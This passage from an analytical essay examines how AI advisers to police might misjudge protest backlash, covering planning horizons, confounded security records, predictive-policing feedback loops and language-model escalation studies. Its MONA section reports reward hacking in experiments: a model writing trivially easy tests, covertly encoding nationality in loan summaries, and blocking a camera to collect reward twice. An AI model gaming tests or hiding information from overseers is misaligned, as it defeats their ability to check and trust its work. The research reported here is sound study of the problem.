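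Developers have further reasons to keep horizons short. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a situation's prospects partly from their own estimate of the next situation's prospects, so errors can build up over a long chain. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a low discount factor can act as a *regulariser*, something that stops a system from fitting noise, and that raising it tends to bring accumulated bias. It adds that, for systems trained to reach a stated goal, the data contain less information about how an action relates to the goal as the horizon lengthens, and the system starts to rely on incidental features of the situation instead. Anticipating backlash over forty weeks is a long task with rare rewards, and the paper points out that shortening the horizon does not solve the problem for such tasks.

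A system could perhaps learn its own horizon. Samiei and colleagues trained several sets of estimates side by side, each with a different discount factor, along with a small network that learned how much to rely on each set. In simple grid worlds, the best effective horizon ranged from about 16 steps for collecting scattered rewards to 128 for reaching a distant prize before it vanished, and the combined system adapted as the task changed. In the last task, though, it often gave most weight to discount factors other than the best ones. It also had thousands of attempts at each task, with every reward visible by the end, whereas no police force has thousands of completed crackdowns to learn from.

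### What happens when the horizon changes

Three recent papers study horizon problems directly, using abstract decision problems, simulated careers and games of chance. None uses security data. They can show that a horizon may cause certain failures, but not how common those failures are in real advisers.

In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) examine systems that learn from a fixed set of past records and cannot try anything new. Developers often train such systems on short segments of the records, which can make learning more stable. Nidadala and Guthi prove that training on short segments can lead a system to choose an arbitrarily worse course of action, even with unlimited data and a perfect learning method.

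The proof uses a small example in which the system chooses at each step between a greedy action worth 1 point and a patient action worth nothing. If it ever takes the greedy action, it loses M points after the training window has closed. With 21 steps and a penalty of 1,000, always taking the greedy action scores 21 points inside the window and −979 overall, while always taking the patient action scores zero. The shortened objective counts only the points inside the window, so it always favours the greedy action. Because M can be any size, there is no limit to how much this choice can lose. More data would not help, since the system already maximises the objective it was given, and that objective omits the penalty.

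Nidadala and Guthi give two other examples, in which the system cannot tell good choices from bad ones at all. In one, the training segments start just after the decisive choice and end just before its result. A security equivalent would be a set of eight-week records that each begin the week after police in a city either made arrests or opened talks. If police made arrests in one city and opened talks in another, and both cities were quiet for those eight weeks, the records would be identical. In the other example, the two paths differ, but the system's description of each situation leaves out the difference. An adviser that describes a city only by its number of protests could not tell contentment from fear.

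The paper lists several conditions under which a shorter horizon might be safe. The most useful is that short-run results rank the options in the same order as full results. Being able to tell the options apart is not enough, because the system in the greedy example could do that perfectly. A surrogate index adds early signs of later trouble and is meant to meet the ranking condition. In the forty-week example, a simple count of incidents fails that condition for every window of 21 weeks or less.

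A proof by constructed example shows only that the failure is possible. Nidadala and Guthi accept that shorter horizons have improved results on hard benchmarks, and they don't argue against using them in general.

The second paper, *Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026), gives a reason not to expect too much from a longer horizon. Maass and Janzen simulated jobs in which the most rewarding activity also does the most physical damage. In one simulation, a learning system managed a bricklayer's career of up to 49 years, choosing how to divide time among seven construction activities and how hard to work. The career ended early if the bricklayer did too little of the main activity over five years. The system did not discount later rewards, but it still failed in all 20 training runs, and the average career ended at age 27.8.

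Maass and Janzen then let the system train on simulated careers that continued past the point where they would have ended, with a penalty for each year that broke the rule. This gave it experience of the later years, but the average career became shorter, ending at 24.7. The penalty didn't stop the system from learning to abandon the main activity altogether, which was what ended careers.

Restricting the available actions worked much better. When Maass and Janzen fixed the division of time between activities and let the system choose only how hard to work, all ten runs reached the retirement age of 65, with or without the extra experience of later years. A second simulation, of a professional basketball career lasting 20 seasons, showed the same pattern.

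The restricted systems still did more damage than necessary. In eight of the ten bricklaying runs, the simulated worker started at maximum effort and slowed down only as the damage built up. The knee ended with a condition score of 0.52, compared with 0.79 under the best plan the researchers could calculate. Within the first 1% of training in those eight runs, the worker was already consistently starting its career at maximum effort. Training on careers of 13, 20, 30 or 49 years made no difference to the final score of such runs. The simulated warning signal, similar to pain, became informative only at damage levels that the unrestricted system's careers never lasted long enough to reach.

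Backlash could be hard to learn for similar reasons. The reward for a crackdown is large and immediate, and signs of trouble may appear only after the police have committed themselves. The success of restricted actions also fits the case for side constraints, which don't depend on the adviser learning about backlash. But Maass and Janzen took their restriction from the best plan, which they had already calculated, so the restriction gave the system part of the answer. Nobody can do that calculation for policing a protest movement. The harmful effect of the longer horizon may also depend on the penalty they used, and both simulations use the same software.

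The third paper, *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), studies agents that act for someone with a longer horizon than their own. Such an agent must stop when it runs out of a resource, such as money or a user's patience. It loses nothing further after that, but the *principal*, the person it works for, may have to live with the remaining damage.

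In their main example, an AI assistant chooses between a moderate answer and an extreme one. The moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points of user satisfaction and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an average of 7. The extreme answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an average of 4.5. When only one round and 10 points of satisfaction remain, the assistant cannot lose more than 10. For the assistant, the averages become 8 and 9, so it picks the extreme answer.

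Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that short horizons combined with low resources can lead to such gambles, while longer horizons make the agent protect its own survival. The horizon may have to be much longer to change the agent's choice if the alternative is only slightly less likely to end the process. In one of their worked problems, the agent stopped taking the risky option only when the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

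A planning tool for a police force close to losing control of the streets would be in a similar position if it were scored only until Sunday night. It could favor a plan with a small chance of a massacre because most of the consequences of a massacre would not count toward its score. A long horizon is also dangerous. If the process ends when the government falls, an adviser with a long horizon has a strong incentive to keep the government in power, and it might recommend harsher repression to do so. The researchers did not test this inference from the theory. Their model also has a single resource and an agent that is given all the odds in advance.

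Research on counterterrorism comes closer to the subject, although it too is a model, not data. *Optimal Control of Counter-Terrorism Tactics* (Bayón, Fortuny Ayuso and colleagues, 2025) reworks a 2008 model by Caulkins, Grass and colleagues that divides tactics into "fire" and "water". Fire tactics, such as drone strikes and indiscriminate checkpoints, remove terrorists but also increase recruitment. Water tactics, such as arrests based on good intelligence, cost more but don't harm innocent people. In the model, the government minimises the cost of terrorism and of both tactics over an infinite horizon, with a discount rate of 5% a year.

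With the standard numbers, the best policy uses no fire against an organisation smaller than 6.25% of the size it would reach if left alone. Above that size it uses both tactics. The threshold is the size at which a small amount of fire creates as many recruits as it removes. It would be the same at any discount rate, because recruitment in the model rises at the moment of the strike, with no delay. A government with a one-week horizon would therefore get the same advice about when to avoid fire. If recruits appeared months after the strikes instead, an impatient government would start using fire against smaller groups. The model also doesn't separately count harm to innocent people, so it could recommend more fire than a government that counted this harm would accept.

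### Borrowing foresight from an overseer

Some AI safety researchers want to shorten the horizon because a system rewarded for results far in the future has more time to find ways of cheating, including plans whose steps all look harmless. For example, an adviser rewarded for low recorded crime over forty weeks might first recommend closing neighbourhood reporting desks to save money, then recommend raids whose consequences nobody would record. A longer horizon would make this plan more rewarding.

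Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method to prevent this. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The system learns only from the reward for its current step, as if γ were zero, so it gains nothing by preparing a trick for later. To stop it from being short-sighted, an overseer looks at each proposed action and adds a second reward for how useful the action seems for the future:

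reward = immediate result + overseer's estimate of later benefit

The system therefore relies on the overseer's foresight instead of its own. In the reporting desk example, the adviser would recommend closing the desks only if the overseer thought closing them was a good idea in itself.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small experiments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that bad programs passed. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it had not seen.

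In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them using only the summaries. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summaries, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. In the third experiment, a simple grid world, an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to do so.

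The overseer must not base approval on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval, the hidden use of nationality came back. Their approach conflicts with the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, which shows raters the simulated consequences of advice before they judge it. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight because rewards based on outcomes can teach the model tricks that the rater doesn't notice.

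Late outcomes are the best evidence of backlash, and a security adviser whose reward excludes them loses the most direct way to learn about it. But including them gives the adviser a reason to manipulate the records. Whether to include them depends partly on how capable the adviser is. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and intend it for future ones whose plans people could not follow. They also acknowledge that it does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as wording a recommendation to please the commander.

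### If the overseer is short-sighted too

In the forty-week example, the immediate result of the crackdown is 10 fewer incidents in week 1. Its later effect is a net increase of 66, with 30 fewer incidents in weeks 2 to 4 and 96 more after week 8. An overseer who foresees all of this will subtract 66 from the crackdown's score, and the adviser will learn not to recommend it. An overseer who thinks only about the first month will add 30 to the score. The adviser will then learn to recommend the crackdown, and nothing in its training can correct the mistake.

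An adviser trained in the ordinary way on forty weeks of results might discover a backlash that its overseers did not believe in. MONA prevents this by design, because the system learns only plans whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation, giving the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that experts first took for a blunder. MONA would probably not have taught the program that move. A commander who has never waited long enough to see restraint work could also mistake it for a blunder.

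The overseer's foresight doesn't have to be exact. The crackdown prevents 40 incidents, so an overseer who expects more than 40 of the 96 later incidents, or about two-fifths of them, will still reject it. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar when they added random errors to the overseer's estimates in the grid world. Better foresight led to better behaviour, but even with large errors they could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

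Random errors are easier to handle, however, because an overseer who overestimates backlash one day and underestimates it the next will be roughly right on average. Commanders who all learned their trade from the first month's figures will consistently err in the same direction, and training will pass that error on to the adviser. The grid-world experiment did not test consistent errors.

Some people with experience of such operations think the error is common. In *AI Enhanced Risks to Irregular Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Tyler Fleming, a former non-commissioned officer who worked with American special forces, lists campaigns that met their immediate aims but went wrong later, including American support for Afghan fighters against the Soviet Union and the French intervention in Mali in 2013. Fleming argues that few people could have predicted the long-term results, and that AI will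 speed up operations and leave less time to correct them. Because the essay selects failures, it can't show how often early success turns into later failure, and most of its cases are not repression. But if Fleming is right that even experienced planners rarely foresee such effects, a method that depends on their foresight has a weak foundation.

Developers could look for foresight elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer might consult a research team or a *prediction market*, in which people bet on future events. A panel advising the police could include officers, historians of protest and people from the neighbourhoods concerned. It could also use published studies of other crackdowns, since those results don't depend on anything the adviser did. However, outside forecasters might correctly predict that a plan will score well without mentioning that it does so by cheating,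 and the overseer would then approve it.

A compromise is to let the system learn from real results over a short window and ask the overseer only about what comes afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that does this. With an eight-week window, the records would show that the crackdown had prevented 40 incidents, and the panel would have to estimate only the later effect. The panel would not have to guess at things the police can measure, but the hardest part of the forecast would still depend on human judgement.

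The police could also check the overseers by recording each panel member's forecast at the time of the decision, comparing it with events forty weeks later, and giving more say to the members who had been right. This would gradually let some information about outcomes back into the adviser's training. Farquhar and colleagues want to limit such information, but here it would pass through people who can ask how a good result came about. The check would also take a long time to work. With one crackdown a year, a panel would have only ten forecasts to learn from after a decade.

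## What security records can and cannot teach

Even if an adviser has a good measure of public safety and a horizon of several years, it can learn about backlash only from the records its developers give it. The governments in those records chose when to repress, often because they knew something about what was coming. Their choices also affected which protests took place, what people dared to write, and where the police looked for trouble. As a result, an adviser with millions of records can still miss a real backlash or infer one that never happened.

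### Why repressed cities differ from the others

*Confounding* is the distortion that occurs when whatever leads to an action also affects the result attributed to that action. In the invented table below, repression has no effect, so each kind of city will have the same number of protests next month whether or not the police crack down.

| Kind of city | Protests next month, either way | Cities repressed | Cities left alone |
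|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Calm | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Protest about to fade | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| Protest about to grow | 15 | 20 | 80 |

In the case of the tense and calm cities, the police send forces where they expect unrest, so most of the cities they repress are tense. The repressed cities go on to average 16.8 protests, while the others average 7.2. An adviser that compares these averages will conclude that repression causes 9.6 extra protests per city, even though it causes none.

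The other 200 cities all have equally large protests today. The police tend to wait until crowds thin and arrests become easier, so they mostly act where protest is about to fade anyway. The repressed cities average 7 protests and the others 13, so the adviser will conclude that repression prevents 6 protests.

More data of the same kind would make these averages more precise but no more accurate. Comparing tense cities only with other tense cities would help, since both groups average 20. But the adviser can do that only if somebody recorded which cities were tense. The police may have relied on unrecorded signs, such as an informer's tip or the mood at a meeting.

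The adviser also needs records from some tense cities where the police held back. If a force cracks down in every tense city, the adviser has no cases of restraint to compare with the crackdowns. An adviser can cause this problem itself, because a force that always follows its advice will record only one response to each kind of situation.

### Protests that never happened

In March 2011 the Zimbabwean authorities learned that the opposition planned to march, so they sent out riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025) use the episode in *Surveillance of Repression* to illustrate prevention, which leaves much less public evidence than force against a crowd. A database of protests would have no entry for the planned march, just as it would have none for a day when nobody wanted to march.

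*Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Conrad, 2016) describes two reasons some protests never take place, which leaves them out of security records. Governments stop some groups in advance with curfews, surveillance, bans and arrests. Other groups expect repression and stay at home, so neither protest nor repression occurs, even though the government was ready to use force. The groups that march anyway are unusually willing to face repression.

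Suppose 100 groups plan marches, of which 60 are half-hearted and 40 determined. Preventive arrests stop 55 of the half-hearted groups and 10 of the determined ones, so 35 groups march, only 5 of them half-hearted. If the police then use force against every march and only the half-hearted groups give up, force stops 5 of the 35 groups, or 14%. In a similar country without preventive arrests, all 100 groups would march and force would stop 60% of them. An adviser trained on records from one country would badly misjudge how often force works in the other.

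The records leave out the 65 marches that the arrests prevented. They may show the arrests followed by a quiet week, but they will also show arrests of people who had planned nothing. An adviser that cannot tell the two kinds of arrest apart cannot determine how much protest the arrests prevented.

Ritter and Conrad looked for signs of this filtering in daily records from 1,159 provinces in 54 African countries between 1990 and 2012. They measured how dissent affects repression rather than the reverse, but the missing cases distort estimates of either effect. To address this, they used rainfall as an *instrument*, something that changes the supposed cause and can affect the result only through that cause. They argue that rain should keep half-hearted protesters at home, while the police follow orders in any weather.

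Ritter and Monroe (2024) corrected errors in the data, which changed their figures slightly (Conrad now publishes as Monroe). In a simple comparison, each additional protest, strike or riot comes with 0.23 more acts of repression in the same province on the same day. When they use rainfall, the estimate is 0.27 in democracies and almost exactly zero in non-democracies, where they expect governments to rely more on prevention. The near-zero estimate fits their argument that a government facing only determined groups has no obvious best response, and so sometimes represses and sometimes gives way.

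The corrected tables also show slightly more dissent on rainier days, rather than less, in African democracies and in a parallel analysis of American states. If rain doesn't affect dissent by keeping people at home, the estimates for those places are harder to trust.

### Prevention makes protest harder to predict

Andirin and colleagues argue that prevention also changes which protests a forecaster gets to see. In their model, an opposition with a grievance can announce a protest openly, plan one in secret at some cost, or do nothing. The government sees any announcement and picks up clues about secret plans. It blocks a protest whenever the probability of one is above

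p* = ρ / L

where ρ is the cost of blocking it, for example by closing streets or shutting down the internet, and L is the government's expected loss if the protest goes ahead. If blocking costs 2 and a protest would cost 10, the government blocks every protest that it thinks is more than 20% likely. The only protests left to record are those that it thought improbable.

A good forecast can spoil the data for the next one. Suppose an adviser gives Saturday's march a 90% chance of happening, and the police arrest the organisers on Friday. Nobody marches, and the records now contain strong warning signs followed by a quiet weekend. If the developers retrain the adviser without including the arrests in the data, it will learn that those signs are harmless.

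The Intercept (2025) reported that in October 2023 Dataminr, a social media surveillance company, alerted Los Angeles police to a protest over Gaza two days in advance. Thousands of people rallied peacefully with many police nearby. A model trained on that event could learn which online activity comes before a rally. If the police had blocked every rally they heard about, no rally would have followed the same activity.

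To test the idea, Andirin and colleagues used alerts that the risk management firm Crisis24 wrote for business clients between 2010 and 2019. In the average country, the firm had flagged about 47% of protest days in advance. Their index of prevention is 1 in any month without a protest that the firm had flagged in advance, and 0 otherwise. They examined seven episodes of martial law or emergency rule. In the six months after tighter restrictions began in practice, the index rose by an average of 0.37, well above the 0.17 that chance could plausibly produce. In Bahrain in 2011, protests continued under martial law, but protests that Crisis24 could flag in advance became rare.

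Seven episodes is a small sample, and the researchers had to judge when restrictions actually began and ended. When they used the official dates instead, the rise was only 0.15, which could be chance. The index also gives a country with no protests the same score whether its people are contented or terrified. Andirin and colleagues treat the index as an upper limit on how willing a government is to prevent protest.

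They also found that the choice of database matters a great deal. Crisis24 included only 24% of the protests in large Iranian cities that an expert had catalogued. GDELT, which collects events automatically from news reports, included 76%, but only 49% of the protests it listed matched one in the expert's catalogue. A developer choosing between them would have to accept either many missing protests or many doubtful ones.

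In the model, governments turn to prevention when using force against protesters becomes more damaging to them. Andirin and colleagues found that foreign governments announced more human rights sanctions after visible suppression but not after prevention. Developers who try to make an adviser gentler by penalising it only for violence at protests could likewise push it towards early arrests and street closures, whose consequences are hardest to find in the records.

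### What frightened people do not write

People under repression also hide their opinions to stay safe, so their behaviour contains less information for AI to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this an "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The more a government represses, the worse its AI should perform.

Yang tested this on Chinese censorship. As Farrell describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. The drop in accuracy was larger in times of crisis, "when people reveal their true preferences", according to the abstract reproduced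 in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

Training on additional censored posts made almost no difference to the model's accuracy. Accuracy improved significantly when the training data also included posts that Chinese speakers had written about similar subjects on Twitter, which the Chinese government did not censor. These posts gave the model examples of language that people avoided on Weibo. A repressive government may therefore get better training data from countries where people can criticise it.

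Imported data can't solve the problem completely. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) points out that people in China use puns, homophones and cultural references that rarely appear on foreign platforms, and that platforms still employ human censors for ambiguous cases. Protesters against pandemic controls held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a filter to recognise. Law advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that they don't give censors more examples of coded language.

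Yang studied how well AI recognises sensitive posts, not how well it forecasts revolts or chooses between arrests and talks. But an AI security adviser that reads social media would probably have the same difficulty, because after a crackdown there would be fewer angry posts for it to read. Its forecasts might look excellent for years, since quiet is easy to predict while people are afraid, and then fail in the crisis the government wanted them for.

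Censorship can also distort a model's general picture of politics. Yang and Margaret Roberts (2021) found that models trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, learned different associations for ideas such as democracy and collective action than models trained on Chinese Wikipedia. Interviewed by Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts says that a government relying on AI with gaps in its political knowledge could undermine its own surveillance.

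In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest in China with data on almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition AI after unrest, and the purchases appear to have reduced later unrest rather than provoked more. The firms that won the contracts later developed more software for both the government and commercial customers.

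The places that bought the most AI had recently had the most unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less AI would have been misleading. The researchers instead looked at weather that makes protest more likely, and checked whether it had a weaker effect in places that had already bought the technology. It did, which suggests that the AI discouraged people from protesting when they otherwise would have.

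This is consistent with Yang, because facial recognition doesn't depend on people being honest. A camera can record a frightened person's face as easily as a contented person's. The technology can identify who marched last week without revealing how many others would like to march. A government could therefore use it to make protest more dangerous while learning less about what people think.

The result has its own problems. The count of unrest comes from GDELT, and Andirin and colleagues found that GDELT captured none of the protests in an expert's two-year database for China. Places that bought more AI may also have strengthened their policing in other ways, and the analysis could not fully separate the effects of those changes from the effects of AI. A study of a few years also can't show whether people will stay quiet if the threat of punishment weakens, as it did in Ukraine.

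### Patrols that produce their own evidence

In a *feedback loop*, a system's recommendations change the data it later learns from. The best-known account for policing is *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018), which represents a crime forecast as an urn of coloured balls.

Suppose red balls stand for district A and blue balls for district B. Each morning the police draw a ball, patrol the district it stands for, and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers an incident, they add another ball of the same colour. Let p be the share of red balls, and let a and b be the chances that a patrol discovers an incident in A and in B. On an average day, the police add

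p × a red balls and (1 − p) × b blue balls.

If the urn starts half red, with a = 0.11 and b = 0.10, about 52% of the new balls will be red at first, in line with A's slightly higher number of incidents. As the urn gets redder, the police patrol A more often, discover more incidents there, and add more red balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of red balls approaches 100%, so the police end up almost never visiting B, even though it has nearly as many incidents as A.

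If the two districts are equally troubled, the split of patrols settles at a level that depends on chance and on the starting mix of balls. A district that begins with three-quarters of the balls, perhaps because of past over-policing, will keep three-quarters of the patrols on average, and the data will not correct the imbalance.

Ensign and colleagues also offer a repair. The police add a ball for a discovery in A only with probability 1 − p, and for one in B only with probability p, so discoveries in heavily patrolled districts count for less. The average additions become

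p × a × (1 − p) red and (1 − p) × b × p blue.

The shares p and 1 − p now appear on both sides and cancel, leaving a ratio of a to b. The urn settles at about 52% red, which matches the real difference. The correction works because the police know how likely they were to visit each district. A force that doesn't record why it sent patrols somewhere can't adjust the same way.

Residents' reports depend less on where the police go. Including them weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it, and residents may report less after police violence. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated crime in Bogotá and trained a forecast only on victims' reports. The forecast still put some hot spots in the wrong places because people in some districts were less likely to report crimes.

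Evidence from real deployments is more mixed than the urn model suggests. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) analysed a Los Angeles experiment in which police used an algorithm's predictions on some days and human analysts' predictions on others, chosen at random. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. But the experiment was too short to reveal a feedback loop that builds over years, and it covered burglary and car crime, which victims often report.

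Journalists at The Markup and Gizmodo examined millions of predictions made for American police forces by the company PredPol. They found in 2021 that the software had directed police disproportionately to poorer neighbourhoods and to those with more black and Latino residents. A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could real differences in crime or in reporting, and the predictions alone aren't enough to determine the cause.

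Political policing should be more vulnerable than burglary patrols. A burglary victim has a reason to call the police, but people who attend a banned meeting don't report themselves, so the police find such meetings mainly where they look. Repression may also cause real unrest, which the urn model leaves out. If a raid angers residents, the adviser will count the unrest as confirming its prediction, as with the wrongly detained people who joined the opposition, and may recommend more raids.

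### The bombing of South Vietnamese hamlets

During the Vietnam War, an algorithm contributed to this kind of loop, and an accident in its design later let researchers measure the damage. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin describe the case in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018).

The American military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to track which South Vietnamese hamlets were secure and which were under the influence of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Advisers in the field regularly answered questions about each hamlet. An algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions on security, politics and economic life into a score between 1 (least secure) and 5 (most secure). The computer rounded this score to the nearest whole number before printing it. Planners used the rounded scores when they allocated air strikes, and hamlets with lower scores were more likely to be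 bombed.

Comparing bombed hamlets with unbombed ones would have shown mostly that the military bombed insecure places. The rounding made it possible to avoid this problem. A score of 2.49 was rounded down to 2 and a score of 2.51 was rounded up to 3, so a hamlet with the lower score was more likely to be bombed even though the two were almost equally secure. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just below each rounding point with hamlets just above it. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity*. It is a kind of *natural experiment*, a study in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is exposed to something.

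Rounding changed only the chance of being bombed, so the difference in later insurgency has to be scaled up:

effect of bombing = difference in insurgency / difference in bombing

Suppose that the military bombed 40% of the hamlets just below a rounding point and 30% of those just above it, and that insurgent squads later operated in 41% of the hamlets just below the point and 38% of those just above it. The 10-point difference in bombing goes with a 3-point difference in squads, so bombing a hamlet raised the chance of an insurgent squad by 3/10, or 30 percentage points.

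The actual estimate was similar in size. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised a hamlet's chance of having a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. On average, 38% of hamlets had one. The chance of an insurgent attack rose by 9 percentage points. Bombing also strengthened the insurgents' political organisation and weakened the local government that the United States was trying to build up.

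Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered the next score the algorithm gave it and made further bombing more likely. Someone reading the printed scores would have seen that dangerous hamlets stayed dangerous after the military bombed them, and could have concluded that they needed more bombing.

This method is valid only if the rounding affected hamlets solely through air strikes. If a lower score also brought in more ground troops, for example, the troops could have caused part of the effect. Dell and Querubin looked for such differences and found little sign of them. The estimate also applies only to hamlets whose scores were near a rounding point, and much of the information on insurgency came from the same advisers whose answers produced the scores.

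Their second comparison bears more directly on what a different policy would have achieved. It looks at a boundary between two military regions, where the US Marines on one side put more emphasis on protecting hamlets and winning residents' support, while the US Army on the other relied more on overwhelming firepower. Near the boundary, the Army's approach plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This evidence is weaker than the rounding result because the two regions could have differed in other ways.

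Lyall found that near-random shelling in Chechnya reduced attacks, while a study of near-random bombing in Vietnam found that it increased them. Both studies deal with confounding unusually well, so neither is easy to dismiss. An AI adviser trained on only one of these wars would learn a lesson that was wrong for the other.

### Learning from an adviser's own cut-offs

Many security advisers use cut-offs that create a similar natural experiment. If a force raids every district with a risk score of 70 or more, a district that scores 71 gets a raid and one that scores 69 does not, although they may be almost identical. Comparing districts just above and just below the cut-off forty weeks later could show whether the raids reduced or increased unrest. The force would not have to repress anyone for the sake of an experiment, because it already uses the cut-off.

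Dell and Querubin could do their work only because enough of the old records survived. To allow a similar study, a police force would need to keep the exact score rather than just a "high risk" or "low risk" label, along with the cut-off in force that day and what officers actually did. It would also have to follow the districts it left alone as carefully as those it raided. The measure of unrest should come from something other than police activity, such as hospital records or an independent survey, because the extra officers in raided districts would find more incidents simply by being there.

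Even with good records, it might take years to get an answer. In the forty-week example, detecting the later backlash could take 175 crackdowns and as many comparison cases. Suppose 120 districts a year fall just above the cut-off and 120 just below it. If the force raided every district above it and none below, it would have enough cases in about a year and a half, and would then need another forty weeks to see the last results.

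But commanders don't always follow a score. If crossing the cut-off raises the chance of a raid only from 20% to 70%, the measured difference between the two groups is half as large as it would be if they did. The force then needs four times as many cases, or 700 in each group, which would take almost six years to collect. Districts that fall just below the cut-off one month and just above it the next would make the comparison even less clear.

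Officers can ruin the comparison by adjusting scores. If an officer who wants to raid a district can change its score from 68 to 71, the districts just above the line will include those that officers were already most worried about. This is much easier with a simple score that officers can edit than it would have been in Vietnam, where an adviser would have had to work out how the algorithm combined 169 answers.

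Governments also move their cut-offs. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its controls and then abruptly loosens them. If a force lowers its cut-off from 70 to 60 during a tense month, comparing that month with a calmer one would reintroduce confounding. The force could still compare districts just above and just below the cut-off within each month, if it recorded what the cut-off was. That would show the effect of raiding borderline districts. It would not show the effect of raiding the most dangerous districts, where commanders may be most tempted to use force, because almost all of those districts are raided.

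## What language models advise

A language model can learn from reading alone that crackdowns sometimes backfire, even before a police force has spent years collecting comparable cases. Its training text probably includes histories of the Iranian revolution, news reports from Bangladesh and much of the published research on repression. But reading doesn't test the model's own advice against what happens after a crackdown.

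### Reciting, forecasting and recommending

A model only has to summarise what it has read to explain that mass arrests can make a protest movement grow. It also needs some idea of how often backlash happens, and what makes it more likely, to forecast protests in one city over the next six months. If it is advising a commander on how to handle an upcoming march, its recommendation also depends on what the commander wants to achieve.

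Even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad recommendation. Suppose a model correctly estimates that mass arrests have a 60% chance of preventing 10 protests and a 40% chance of causing 30 extra ones. The average effect is

0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = +6

so the arrests add six protests on average. But the most likely result is 10 fewer protests, and a model that plans for the most likely result will recommend the arrests.

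One experiment comes close to separating whether a model knows about a danger from whether it uses that knowledge. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) simulated an international crisis in which a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, played the leaders of eight nations for 14 days. They scored each action from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear escalation, then tried several changes to the set-up.

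| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing objectives against unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Ask for private thoughts on de-escalation | 57% |
| Make the model's word choices almost free of randomness | 48% |

The research summary made little difference to escalation, but an instruction to think about de-escalation reduced it substantially. That instruction hints at the answer the user wants, so the model may simply have complied. Removing randomness (last row) reduced escalation almost as much as the best instruction did, even though it gives a model no new knowledge. The summary warned that adversaries might misread military moves, but not that force could produce more resistance. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a lower escalation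 score doesn't necessarily mean better advice.

Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, studied authoritarian attitudes in 17 models and found a similar gap between stated views and choices. The models rated survey statements, such as one calling for law and order instead of more civil rights, and discussed them in their own words. They also chose how to act in 120 short scenarios and completed 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues. The models very rarely supported harming people with an authority's approval in the written discussions, but they often chose actions that reflected such support in the scenarios.

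The ratings barely predicted how often a model expressed authoritarian views in the realistic tasks, with a correlation of 0.01. The correlation was 0.56 for the scenario choices and 0.65 for the written discussions. All three figures are very uncertain because only 14 models were compared. None of the tasks included a question about whether repression works, but the results suggest that asking a model to rate its agreement with "repression is counterproductive" would reveal little about the plans it would write.

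Police may never ask a language model for a plan, but its summaries can still influence their decisions. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years, some of which are already being trialled. Most involve summarising, searching, transcribing or drafting, and none involves advising on public order. But if several intelligence reports mention anger over last month's arrests and the model leaves this out of its summary, the commander has less reason to expect a backlash.

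### Limits on rights during unrest

The most direct evidence on how civil unrest affects models' acceptance of coercion comes from *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4.1 write scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The restriction was either mild or severe, and it came in ordinary times, in a state of emergency over civil unrest, or in one over a natural disaster. There were 144 scenarios, one for each combination, and the researchers translated them from English into seven other languages, for a total of 1,152.

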